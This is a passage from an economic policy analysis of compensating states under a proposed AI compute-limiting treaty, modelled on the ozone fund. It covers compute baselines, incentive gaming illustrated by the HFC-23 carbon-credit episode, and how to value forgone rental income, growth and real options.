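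Power is easier to check from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten put 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, which is also roughly the size above which data centres can be reliably identified in satellite images by their cooling equipment. But the amount of compute per megawatt varies between sources. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate, a quota of 100 megawatts allows 100,000 H100s. The Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, which would allow only about 64,000 under the same quota. The Decoder's worldwide figures, 15 million H100-equivalents drawing just over 10 gigawatts, would allow almost 150,000. Some of the difference may come from what each figure includes, such as cooling. A power quota also allows more compute as chips become more efficient, and meter readings don't show whether electricity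 is used for AI or for another steady load, such as cryptocurrency mining. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some as large as 500 megawatts.

Counting forgone training runs would be a poor way to measure how much compute a state has given up, even though most of the drafts that set a number restrict runs above a threshold. At the per-chip speed assumed earlier for 16 H100s, 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ operations in under three hours and 10²⁷ in 116 days, if they could all work on one model. The strictest ban would therefore rule out almost any serious training run on such a cluster, while the loosest would rule out only runs that occupied all of it for about four months. A count of forgone runs would treat a run just above the limit and one a thousand times larger as equal losses.

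Accelerator-years in H100-equivalents are probably the least bad unit, as long as a technical body sets the conversion when a new chip comes out and doesn't revise it afterwards. The unit still doesn't account for better algorithms. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, 100,000 H100s could do after three years what would have taken 2.7 million at the start. The chips the state never bought would have become more useful by the same factor, so this doesn't close the gap with its rivals. But it may lead the treaty's parties to tighten the quota. To keep capability constant, they would have to cut a quota of 100,000 to about 33,000 in the second year and 11,000 in the third, which would increase forgone compute even if the state had never planned to expand.

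### Growth that never happened

Ozone baselines were mostly past use, which a government could look up. Most forgone compute consists of chips that nobody ordered.

An ozone-style baseline, which averages past years, can miss what a state gives up when its stock of compute is growing quickly. Suppose a state's stock of accelerators has doubled every year, from 25,000 to 50,000 and then 100,000, and the state now agrees to freeze it. The three-year average is about 58,000, so the state would be 71 percent over its baseline and would be counted as giving up nothing, even though it may have been about to buy another 100,000 chips.

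The fund would have to project the stock forward instead. The same state has 100,000 H100-equivalents and would freeze its stock for three years. The largest data centre in the world in September 2024 was that size, according to Epoch AI. The table gives the number of accelerators the state would have had in each year without the agreement, and the total it forgoes by staying at 100,000.

| Without the agreement | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Accelerator-years forgone |
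|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 150% a year | 250,000 | 625,000 | 1,562,500 | 2,137,500 |
| Doubling every year | 200,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Growth of 50% a year | 150,000 | 225,000 | 337,500 | 412,500 |
| Export controls hold it to 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 60,000 |

With annual doubling, the state is short by 100,000 accelerators in the first year, 300,000 in the second and 700,000 in the third, a total of 1.1 million accelerator-years. Almost two thirds of that total comes from the third year, which is the hardest to predict.

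The amount of compute forgone also depends on when chips are delivered, so a treaty that specified only "doubling" would leave that amount open to dispute. The table assumes that each year's new chips all start running on 1 January. If they arrived evenly through the year, the doubling state would forgo 750,000 accelerator-years, and if they all arrived on 31 December, it would forgo 400,000.

Doubling is a moderate assumption. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, the rate in the table's first row. But in 2023 it grew about sixfold. Applying that rate to this state would have credited it with 21.6 million accelerators by the third year, more than the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

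Every government can argue that its compute would have outgrown its neighbours', but these claims can't all be true. The states' combined claims shouldn't exceed the number of chips the world could have made. The ozone fund had less need of such a check. Few companies make advanced chips, so their production plans from before the treaty would give a rough ceiling, though it wouldn't show which states would have got the chips.

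### Compute that export controls would have blocked

The figure in the last row of the table is much smaller than the others because another government had already barred the state from buying most of the chips it wanted. If the treaty does not affect those purchases, they are not part of the treaty's incremental cost, and the state has forgone 60,000 accelerator-years, about 5 percent of what it could claim under the doubling assumption.

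The strict reading fits the fund's method better, but it would give some of the states paying into a compute fund a way to cut their bill. These states also control chip exports, and they could tighten the controls just before they signed. A claimant would object, with some justification, that the states paying it had set its baseline. A drafter could answer this by counting only the controls in force on a date before negotiations began.

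Planned gifts raise the same difficulty in reverse, since the donor decides whether they arrive. The 2,000 donated chips disputed in an earlier example could count only if the donor had signed a contract by that date.

It's also hard to know what a country can get under export controls. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China excludes computing that Chinese customers rent from data centres abroad, which American rules generally permit. A government that wanted to include smuggled chips in its baseline would have to admit to them. Domestic production is hard to forecast too. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own Ascend chips, and Epoch AI estimates that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. Nobody could disprove a Chinese negotiator's claim that this share was about to rise quickly.

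Controls might also be lifted. If the parties thought it equally likely that the controls would last all three years or that they would end at once and be followed by doubling, the expected figure would be 580,000 accelerator-years. Neither outcome would produce that figure, and a state that knew more about the odds than the donors did would have an advantage in bargaining over it.

The baseline so far has been a world without the treaty. Donors might prefer to assume the treaty exists and compare joining it with staying out. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members wouldn't sell chips to outsiders, so nearly every country that doesn't make its own chips would be in the position of the last row, or worse. Most of the forgone compute disappears under that comparison. The ozone treaty's trade sanctions similarly reduced what a country could gain by staying out, but the fund still calculated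 a factory's costs as if the factory could otherwise have carried on as before.

### Whose loss it is

Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI. If every country accepted a freeze, and their compute would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the United States would have by far the largest claim to compensation. A compute fund would need a rule like Article 5 to exclude the United States, or it would collect money from poorer countries to compensate the richest.

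Ownership is even more concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and some of it is outside the United States. The company that uses a chip may not be the one that owns it. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts.

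Suppose all 100,000 accelerators in the example are on the state's territory, but an American cloud company owns 60,000 of them. It rents 20,000 to local customers and 40,000 to customers abroad. Local companies own and use the other 40,000. With doubling, each accelerator held at the start counts as 11 forgone accelerator-years.

| Who counts as the loser | Accelerators at the start | Accelerator-years forgone |
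|---|---|---|
| The state where the chips are | 100,000 | 1,100,000 |
| The state whose companies own them | 40,000 | 440,000 |
| The state whose customers use them | 60,000 | 660,000 |

Each rule is based on a real loss. The host would have had the construction work and taxes, the owner the profits, and the customers the use of the machines. But states could choose different rules and count the same accelerators twice. If the host claimed by location while the United States claimed for the 60,000 accelerators its company owns, the two would claim 1.76 million accelerator-years when only 1.1 million had been given up. UNEP's indicative list requires assessors to check for double-counting within a project, and here they would have to check for it between countries.

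The quota itself almost has to be based on location, because inspectors visit buildings. For the payment, following the ozone fund's traditional treatment of foreign owners would give a figure of 440,000. That figure seems right for compensating lost profits, but it is hard on a country whose hospitals and universities rent from an American company. The country would lose the 20,000 accelerators they use and receive nothing for them.

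### Substitutes and idle chips

The closest substitute for a forgone chip is a chip in another country. If the frozen state in the example rents 30,000 accelerators abroad for three years, it has replaced 90,000 of its forgone accelerator-years, and the fund should deduct them from the state's claim. If the quota covers use as well as ownership, the state can't rent them and there is nothing to deduct. The drafters have to use the same definition for the quota and the claim, because otherwise a state could rent chips freely and still be paid for compute it had replaced.

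Under UNEP's list, assessors also consider how far a closed plant could be used for other purposes. A compute cluster will usually be almost entirely reusable. If the treaty restricts only training, the cluster can keep running existing models, so counting its chips as forgone would overstate the loss.

Idle chips are easier to define but can still be miscounted. Epoch AI estimated that 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, out of 20 million sold, assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to operation. If a fund used purchases for the baseline and running chips for the quota, it would count a fifth of the stock as forgone when those chips were still in boxes or waiting for electricity. Chips that the state has to switch off are the only part of the claim an inspector can see, and the only forecast required is how long they would have lasted.

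### How a claimant could enlarge its baseline

A state that expects payment for forgone growth has a reason to appear to be growing fast, and the easiest way is to announce new projects. If the fund accepted a press release about a 300,000-accelerator campus due to open on the day the treaty took effect, the state's claim would rise by 900,000 accelerator-years over three years. Public data would be little help in testing that claim. The Federal Reserve (2026) left China out of its chart of planned AI clusters to 2030 because there was too little information, and it assigned projects with no stated year to 2030.

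A growth baseline would reward a state for building real data centres just before the freeze. If the doubling state added another 20,000 chips, it would hold 120,000, up from 50,000 a year earlier, and its measured growth rate would be 140 percent instead of 100. A fund that projected the last year's growth forward would then calculate a loss of 2.28 million accelerator-years, more than double the original 1.1 million. The state would also have a higher quota and keep the chips. At the $31,000 that Scher and colleagues give for an H100, the chips would cost $620 million, so whether the state profited would depend on the price per accelerator-year.

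The usual defence is a cut-off date, but compute grows too fast for the ozone fund's version. For most countries, the fund's cut-off for HFC factories came almost five years before it adopted the guidelines. A state that doubled its stock every year to reach 100,000 accelerators had only about 3,000 five years earlier. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* makes a similar point about the whole world, where the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all compute even if no chip ever wore out. An early date would disqualify most of a state's compute, while a late one would give it time to buy more. The least bad date is probably the day before governments could reasonably have expected payment, but they won't agree on when that was.

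A state can exaggerate its claim only so far, because it has to show inspectors the chips it claims. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Payment might lead states to declare some of the rest. It could equally encourage a state to borrow chips from a neighbour for the day of the count, so the fund would need serial numbers as well as totals.

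### When HFC-23 became worth more than the product

Chemical companies have already had an incentive of this kind. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme of the 1997 Kyoto climate treaty, makers of the refrigerant HCFC-22 in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a waste product of the manufacturing process, and sell the credits to buyers in rich countries. Each credit stood for a tonne of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

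The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unchecked* (2024) reports the sums involved. A 2007 analysis by law professor Michael Wara found the credits would be worth €4.7 billion by 2012, while destroying the gas would cost about €100 million. The producers were earning almost twice as much from credits as from selling the refrigerant. Gujarat Fluorochemicals, India's largest producer, reported about $187 million from credits and $15.5 million from refrigerants in the 2012 financial year. It used its profits from the scheme to set up a chemical complex that included a new HCFC plant.

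The scheme's designers had foreseen the danger. According to the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 “Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams”*, each plant could earn credits only on refrigerant output up to its highest yearly level between 2000 and 2004. The waste it claimed for could not exceed 3 percent of output, or its lowest yearly rate in that period if lower. Those rules excluded new plants because governments had recognised that paying them could increase production of both gases, according to the UNFCCC, the secretariat of the UN climate convention.

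A careful operator could still lose a lot of money by reducing waste. At €12 a credit, roughly the early price, a hypothetical plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant with 3 percent waste earns about €42 million a year from credits. If its engineers cut the waste to 1.1 percent, it earns about €15 million.

The campaign group Carbon Market Watch examined the plants' monitoring reports in *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010). At 11 of the 17 plants that had received credits, waste stayed at or just above the level that earned the most, although at most plants it had varied much more before the scheme. Two plants produced markedly less waste, one of them only 1.1 percent, in periods when they had used up their allowance and could earn nothing. Another plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its limit, cut back or shut down, and restarted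 on the first day of the next crediting year. The Methodologies Panel counted 12 plants that stopped production when they reached the limit.

Some of this has innocent explanations, though the pauses in production are hard to explain by chemistry. The panel pointed out that waste rates also depend on a plant's load and the age of its catalyst, and that some plants destroyed gas above their limits without getting credits for it. Global emissions of HFC-23 fell from 14,300 to 9,600 tonnes a year between 2006 and 2009, while the scheme was running, so the payments did lead to some destruction of the gas.

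The Russian plants are better evidence, because their incentives changed. They took part in a related scheme with its own rules, and the Environmental Investigation Agency reports that two of them sharply increased their HFC-23 waste in 2011 after limits on the creditable amount were removed. At one, the waste rate rose from around 1 percent to more than 4 percent. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that at a plant in Perm, waste of another gas, sulphur hexafluoride, rose from 2 percent of useful output before credits to 16.9 percent between 2008 and 2010. The article puts the surplus at 28 to 33 million credits. The old limits had evidently restrained the HFC-23 producers, even if producers could still game them.

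### The safeguards that followed

Carbon Market Watch (2011) reported that the scheme's board suspended the HFC-23 rules in 2010. In November 2011 the board lowered the ceiling from 3 percent to 1 percent, slightly below the lowest rate recorded at a participating plant, so plants could no longer earn more by producing more waste. Carbon Market Watch had asked for 0.2 percent.

Even small exceptions needed their own rules. In *Approaches for AM0001*, the CDM Methodologies Panel considered allowing 1.2 percent to companies that also destroyed waste from production lines outside the scheme. The panel saw that a company might build a new line, or run a small one badly, just to qualify. It recommended that the line already exist and be above a minimum size, and that any gas escaping from it count against the company.

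The European Union was the largest buyer of the credits. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) barred them from the EU carbon market from 2013, apart from a short transition, on the grounds that the returns encouraged plants to produce refrigerant "at the maximum level allowed". Prices collapsed, and many companies threatened to release the gas if nobody paid them to burn it.

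Governments then made destruction a legal requirement and paid less for it. The Kigali agreement obliges countries to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable from 2020. In 2021 the Multilateral Fund approved $3.8 million for Mexico's plant, provided the plant released no more than 0.1 kilograms of HFC-23 for every 100 kilograms of refrigerant. The same plant had earned an estimated $136 million from credits between 2006 and 2011. The fund could offer so much less because it was paying the cost of destruction and the destruction was legally required.

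A compute fund can't copy that last step, because a chip that nobody bought has no incineration cost. It could copy the low standard rate by applying the same modest growth assumption to every state's chips installed before the cut-off date, and ignoring announcements and last-minute growth rates. It would also have to keep the baseline unchanged when it renewed the agreement, or each renewal would restart the race to build. At a standard rate of 25 percent a year, the fund would credit the state in the example with forgoing about 177,000 accelerator-years, however fast the state said it would have grown. A state that really was about to double its compute every year would get credit for less than a sixth of what it gave up, and might refuse to sign.

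## What lost economic options are worth

A fund that credited the doubling state with the full 1.1 million accelerator-years would still need a price for each one. It could use what the chips would rent for, that rent minus what the chips would have cost, what the whole economy would have gained from them, or the value of being able to decide about them later. For the same three-year freeze, these methods give totals from zero to hundreds of billions of dollars.

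### What the chips would rent for

The easiest price to find is the hourly rent of an H100:

*gross rental value = hourly rent × 8,760 hours × accelerator-years*

At an illustrative $2 an hour, an accelerator-year is worth $17,520, and 1.1 million of them are worth about $19.3 billion. Actual rents were higher by late 2026. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 on 16 October, while the median advertised price that week was $3.53. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its on-demand price to $4.50 on 1 October, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. One-year contracts had been cheaper, at $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm.

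| H100 price | Per hour | Per accelerator-year | 1.1 million accelerator-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $14,892 | $16.4 billion |
| Illustrative | $2.00 | $17,520 | $19.3 billion |
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $20,586 | $22.6 billion |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $24,002 | $26.4 billion |
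| Advertised median, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $30,923 | $34.0 billion |
| Nebius on demand, from October 2026 (钛媒体) | $4.50 | $39,420 | $43.4 billion |

The advertised and on-demand prices are probably too high for this purpose. SemiAnalysis explains that customers rent most capacity for six months or longer, at prices they negotiate privately, and that on-demand capacity is often what is left over. A state that wanted hundreds of thousands of chips for three years would have paid closer to a contract price.

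Even a good index can move a lot in a month. The Korean reporter 정 (2026) wrote in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the trading platform Ornn put the H100's rental price at $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier. That increase would have added $5.7 billion to the claim. The index of completed rentals implies a price of about $2.62 in mid-September, so two credible price series can differ by about 25% at nearly the same time. A treaty would have to name its index, and would do better to use a yearly average than a single day's price.

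The value also depends on the choice of chip, although the accelerator-year was meant to remove that dependence. Ornn's September price for an H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory, was $4.56 an hour. A B200 rented for $6.75 an hour and counts as about 2.3 H100s by half-precision speed, so it cost roughly $2.97 per H100-equivalent. The same forgone accelerator-year could therefore be worth $2.97, $3.28 or $4.56 an hour, depending on whether the state says it would have bought B200s, H100s or H200s.

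Most of the claim falls in the third year, and nobody knows what an H100-equivalent will rent for by then. If rents started at $2.74 and fell by 30 percent a year as better chips arrived, the total would be $15.7 billion instead of $26.4 billion. But rents might not fall. SemiAnalysis reports that H100 rents rose as Nvidia's next generation came into use, although most observers had expected them to drop. The futures exchange operator CME Group has announced contracts on the rental cost of H100s and B200s, each representing a month of rent. If enough people traded contracts for dates that far ahead, the fund could take its third-year price from them instead of from a negotiator.

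Export controls raise a further problem, because the local price in a state subject to them may differ from the American price. Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"* (2026) describes a daily index of Chinese rental prices that converts chips such as Huawei's Ascend 910B into H100-equivalents, much as a compute fund would have to. If controls make chips scarce in a country, rental prices there may rise. A fund that used local prices might then pay that state more per accelerator-year, but for fewer accelerator-years.

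The treaty itself would also change rents. The 700,000 accelerators that the doubling state would forgo are a small share of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so freezing one state's stock would hardly affect the world price. Freezing every state's stock could push it either way, because chips for permitted uses could become scarcer, or a ban on large training runs could leave many chips without customers. Only prices from before the talks would keep the treaty's own effects out of the fund's payments.

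### What the state saves by not buying them

Rent is revenue, and the state would have had to spend a lot to earn it. The ozone fund's method therefore requires a subtraction:

*net incremental cost = gross rental value − cost of the chips, buildings and power*

Epoch AI estimates that a frontier data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion going to computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives the power draw of a standard server with eight H200s as up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts running costs at $0.9 billion a year for a one-gigawatt site. These figures give a rough cost for one accelerator. The lifetimes and the 10 percent return in the table are assumptions.

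| Cost of one accelerator | Up front | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking, over 4 years | $38,250 | $9,560 |
| Buildings, cooling, land and the rest, over 15 years | $17,850 | $1,190 |
| Running costs | – | $1,150 |
| 10 percent return on the average sum tied up | – | $2,810 |
| Total | $56,100 | $14,710 |

The owner breaks even at about $1.68 an hour. At the October 2025 contract price of $1.70, the gross loss is $16.4 billion but the net loss is $200 million, or two cents an hour. At $2.74, the net loss is $10.2 billion.

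Competition tends to push the net figure towards zero. If renting out chips earns more than the normal return on the money, other companies buy chips and undercut the existing owners until the extra profit is gone. The state's investors could then earn just as much by putting their $56,100 into something else, so an accountant would find that the quota cost them nothing.

The state's customers may still have lost something. Suppose a hospital would have paid up to $5 an hour for chips that rent at $1.70. It would have gained $3.30 for every hour of use, which the owner's accounts don't include. The hospital loses little if it can rent abroad at about the same price, but it loses the whole $3.30 if the quota also covers foreign rentals. The accounts also leave out the tax that the data centre would have paid and the skills of the people who would have run it.

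In late 2026 the market was some way from that competitive equilibrium. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese market report from December, says that B200 rents rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in three months and that cloud companies could recover the cost of a chip in about nine months. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in the preceding weeks. The Chinese report mentions only a small one-off dip in on-demand prices. It also says that Nvidia has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers, which makes it harder to tell how much of the demand would exist without Nvidia's help.

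So the net figure depends heavily on when it is calculated, and also on how long the servers are assumed to last. If they last six years instead of four, the break-even rent falls to about $1.32 and the net loss at the October 2025 price rises from $200 million to $3.7 billion, so a claimant would certainly argue for six. Before the shortage, financial analysts criticised cloud companies for assuming six years. SemiAnalysis has since found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they signed two or three years earlier, some of them through 2028, which makes six years look more reasonable.

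The value of the lost option also depends on what the state planned to do with the chips. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that chip rents rose during 2026 while the price of tokens, the small units of text in which AI services are sold, plunged. A state that planned to rent out its chips would have done well. One that planned to sell AI services on them might have lost money, and by the fund's logic the quota would have saved it from that loss.

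### What the whole economy would have gained

If the optimists are right, most of the value of AI goes to the people who use it. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost. If that held for every forgone chip, $26.4 billion of compute would have produced $132–264 billion of value. But the multiple is an average, based largely on the firm's own experience. A quota would leave the state with 100,000 accelerators, which it would presumably give to the most valuable uses. The work it dropped would be worth less than the average, and the least valuable of that work would be worth only about what the compute cost to rent. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending the fastest, because fairly cheap models could do a lot of their work.

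Economists have tried to estimate the gain for whole countries, with results that differ enormously. The cautious approach adds up tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes how Acemoglu (2025) combined evidence on which tasks generative AI can affect with estimates of the cost savings, and found modest gains over ten years. In outline:

*productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on them*

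If AI affects tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy and makes them 15 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.75 percent. Acemoglu used this method to estimate a gain of at most 0.66 percent over the decade. Readers can check each step of the calculation, but it mostly leaves out new products and faster research, and its inputs come from experiments on the AI models available at the time.

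Goldman Sachs was more optimistic in 2023. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) lists the bank's estimate as 1.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth, which would compound to about 16 percent over ten years if it applied every year. The paper describes most published estimates as conservative, because they rely on historical data that group AI with other information technology.

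The highest estimates come from models in which AI speeds up research, including research on AI, and growth accelerates. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares the scenarios and attributes the gap between them to their assumptions. The high estimates are based on AI that can do everything people can and improve itself, while the low ones are based on only recent AI models and slow adoption.

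Much of the disagreement between them is about bottlenecks. Suppose a research project takes ten hours, and AI makes five of those hours a hundred times faster. The project still takes just over five hours, so output doesn't quite double. Jones and Tonetti (2026) build this into a growth model in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but the tasks it is slow to improve hold back the rest. Jones (2026) makes a similar argument about "weak links". *Bridging Distant Ideas* summarises both, and also covers a model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. AI progress in 2026 has been quick enough that the low estimates look dated, but it's unclear from this how soon the gains will reach national output. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) lists what can go wrong: people may not adopt AI for the tasks it could do, adoption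 may not make them more productive, and the owners may not capture the gains.

To turn any of this into a claim, the fund would have to know how much of the gain from AI depends on the forgone chips. The table is for a hypothetical state with output of $2 trillion a year. It assumes that AI's benefits start when the freeze starts and that the state loses half of them because of the freeze. The one-half share and the 10-point row are both invented.

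| AI's effect without the freeze | Total gain over three years | Half of it | Per forgone accelerator-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent more output after ten years | $36 billion | $18 billion | $16,000 |
| 1.5 points more growth a year | $182 billion | $91 billion | $83,000 |
| 10 points more growth a year | $1,282 billion | $641 billion | $583,000 |

The lowest row is below the rental value at October's prices, and the highest is 24 times that value. Using a tenth instead of a half would cut every claim by four fifths, and no existing study could settle which fraction is closer to the truth. Better algorithms would let the state do more each year with the chips it kept. Its companies might also use foreign models, if the quota allowed it.

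A state's loss would also depend on which other states had joined. If it froze its compute alone, it would still benefit from discoveries made elsewhere. If every state froze, those discoveries would come later, and each state would lose benefits that its own chips would not have produced. An incremental-cost claim based on a state's own forgone compute would leave out this loss, while a claim based on national output might include it without anyone noticing.

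The value of a lost building boom is easier to overstate. Spending on a data centre counts towards national investment, but statisticians subtract imported equipment when they calculate the country's output. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) makes this adjustment and finds that AI investment helped to sustain American growth in the first three quarters of 2025, but by less than the headline spending suggests. For a state that imports all its computing hardware, the $30 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for that hardware would add almost nothing to output at the time of purchase. Part of the other $14 billion per gigawatt might add to output, but the workers it would have employed might find other jobs during the freeze.

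These figures should not be added to the rental value either, because national output already includes what data centres earn. Listing lost rent, lost construction and lost growth separately in a claim would count some of the same dollars more than once.

### The right to decide later

All of this assumes that the state was going to build. Many states haven't decided, and what they lose is the option to build. Suppose a large cluster costs 100 units of currency to build. It has a 20 percent chance of yielding 300, if AI turns out to be very profitable, and an 80 percent chance of yielding 40.

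If the state commits now, its expected result is:

*0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 40 − 100 = −8*

A sensible government won't build AI compute if the project isn't worthwhile. Under an incremental-cost rule, such a government gives up nothing by signing, so the fund pays it nothing.

But the government could also wait until it knows how profitable AI is. If the news is good, it builds and gains 200. If the news is bad, it keeps its money:

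*0.2 × (300 − 100) + 0.8 × 0 = 40*

The right to invest later, which economists call a real option, is worth 40 in this example, and a permanent quota takes it away. For the doubling state, the 700,000 accelerators missing by the third year would cost about $39 billion up front at $56,100 each. If that $39 billion replaces the 100 in the example, the option is worth almost $16 billion.

Uncertainty makes real options more valuable, which is awkward for anyone who has to pay for them. If the expected yield stays at 92 but the good outcome is 400 and the bad one 15, committing now is still worth −8, while waiting is now worth 60. If the yield were certain to be 92, the option would be worthless. Estimates of AI's effect that range from almost nothing to explosive growth therefore support a large option value, even if the average expectation is modest.

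The value also moves in proportion to the probability of success, which is the least certain number in the example.

| Probability that the cluster yields 300 | Value of committing now | Value of waiting to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −34 | 20 |
| 0.2 | −8 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 44 | 80 |

Doubling the probability from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the option's value from 40 to 80. The expected profit from building at once changes by more, from a small loss to a gain of 44. A rule that paid that profit would therefore pay nothing at 0.2 and 44 at 0.4, with payments starting at a probability of about 23 percent. A claimant has an incentive to say 40 percent and a donor to say 10, which would value the option at 80 and 20, with no invoice or market price to settle the difference. The eventual outcome won't show what the probability was either.

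### When the limit has an end date

Donors could reply that a temporary quota takes away much less than a permanent one, and in the simplest case they're right. The state in the example was going to wait anyway. If the quota ends before the state learns how profitable AI is, the state loses nothing, because it can still decide whether to build, as it would have without the quota.

Suppose instead that the quota lasts two years beyond that point, and that the yield of 300 would have come in at 30 a year for ten years before the technology was obsolete. The state loses two of those years, so the good outcome yields 240. The option's value falls from 40 to 28, which means the quota has cost the state 12. A fund that paid the full 40 for this temporary limit would pay more than three times what the state lost.

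That assumes the state can resume on the same terms. Its government might object that competitors will have taken the customers, or that its engineers will have emigrated or forgotten what they knew. If the good outcome yields only 200 after the restart, the option's value falls from 40 to 20. If it yields 100 or less, the option is worth nothing, even though the quota has formally ended. A worse problem may be that the quota prevents the state from learning whether the investment pays, if the only way to find out is to run large clusters. The state would then end the freeze with the same 20 percent chance of the good outcome as before and the same expected loss of 8.

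The evidence on how quickly a latecomer could recover is mixed. A state leaving a freeze would have to wait for computing capacity behind existing customers. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come into service before August or September, and that AI companies were signing contracts for four or five years at a time. New data centres also take time to complete. Epoch AI forecast that the Fairwater data centre would need 18 months to go from its first working phase to full operation.

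Customers seem easier to win back. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic's annualised revenue nearly tripled in one quarter, from $9 billion to over $25 billion, which suggests positions in this market change fast. Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies with locked-in customers don't usually need to cut prices like that. A returning state could also buy newer chips and copy published methods, so it wouldn't have to repeat every step others took while it waited. The state's argument seems stronger for lost skills than for lost customers, though some skills would survive if the quota allowed smaller clusters.

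The claim for permanent damage depends most on whether the state's rivals also stop. If all of them do, they lose the same years and the state's market position stays roughly the same. If the quotas let some states keep growing, or important ones stay outside the treaty, the claim is much stronger. That suggests a larger payment to a state that stops while its competitors continue, although a treaty with that many gaps would also be worth less to the donors.

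### Whether to deduct the danger avoided

Donors to a compute fund might argue that joining saves a state its share of the damage from an AI catastrophe, and that the fund should deduct this saving from its payment, as the ozone fund deducts a factory's savings.

A state's expected savings from lower risk could be large. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the state $1 trillion, and the treaty lowers the probability of one within three years from 3 percent to 1 percent. The expected saving is $20 billion, a little more than the rental value of all 1.1 million accelerator-years at $2 an hour, so the fund would owe the state nothing.

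The ozone fund's practice is a poor precedent for this. The fund deducts only the factory's own savings, such as those from using a cheaper gas. It does not deduct the value of the skin cancers a country avoids as the ozone layer recovers, although a country could estimate that benefit. If it had, it might have paid very little to anyone. For compute, the equivalent of the factory's savings would be the money a state no longer has to spend on testing its large models or securing them against theft.

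The arithmetic is also a problem, because most of the $20 billion comes from other countries' restraint, and the state would get that part whether or not it signed. If its own signature lowers the probability by only a tenth of a percentage point, joining saves it $1 billion, and an incremental-cost calculation could deduct no more than that. For a state whose refusal would make the whole treaty collapse, the calculation could deduct the full $20 billion. The deduction would therefore be largest for the states with the most compute, which the treaty most needs and which are best able to stay out.

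The donors avoid the same catastrophe as the recipient. Each donor could calculate that it gains more from the treaty than it contributes, which gives it a reason to pay. Deducting the recipient's benefit from the payment while ignoring the donor's would only shift the cost to whichever country started with less compute.

Donors would have a point in one case, when a state claims hundreds of billions of dollars because AI was about to transform its economy. Such a claim assumes very capable AI, and the scenarios with the highest growth are also the ones in which a catastrophe is easiest to imagine. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* treats both benevolent superintelligence and human extinction as possible. A claim that counts the profits from such a world should also count the damage. In the worked example, if the outcome that yields 300 also did harm worth 150 to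 the state that built the cluster, the state would gain 50 from building instead of 200, and its option would be worth 10 instead of 40. If the harm exceeded 200, the state wouldn't want to build at all. If most of the harm fell on other countries, though, the state would still value its option at close to 40 and expect those countries to pay for it.

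## What lost military options are worth

A state may also want AI compute for its armed forces and intelligence services, either now or in case of war. Rents and growth forecasts don't measure the loss of this option. No index records a cluster's military value, because armies don't rent military capabilities to each other.

### Secrecy and rivals

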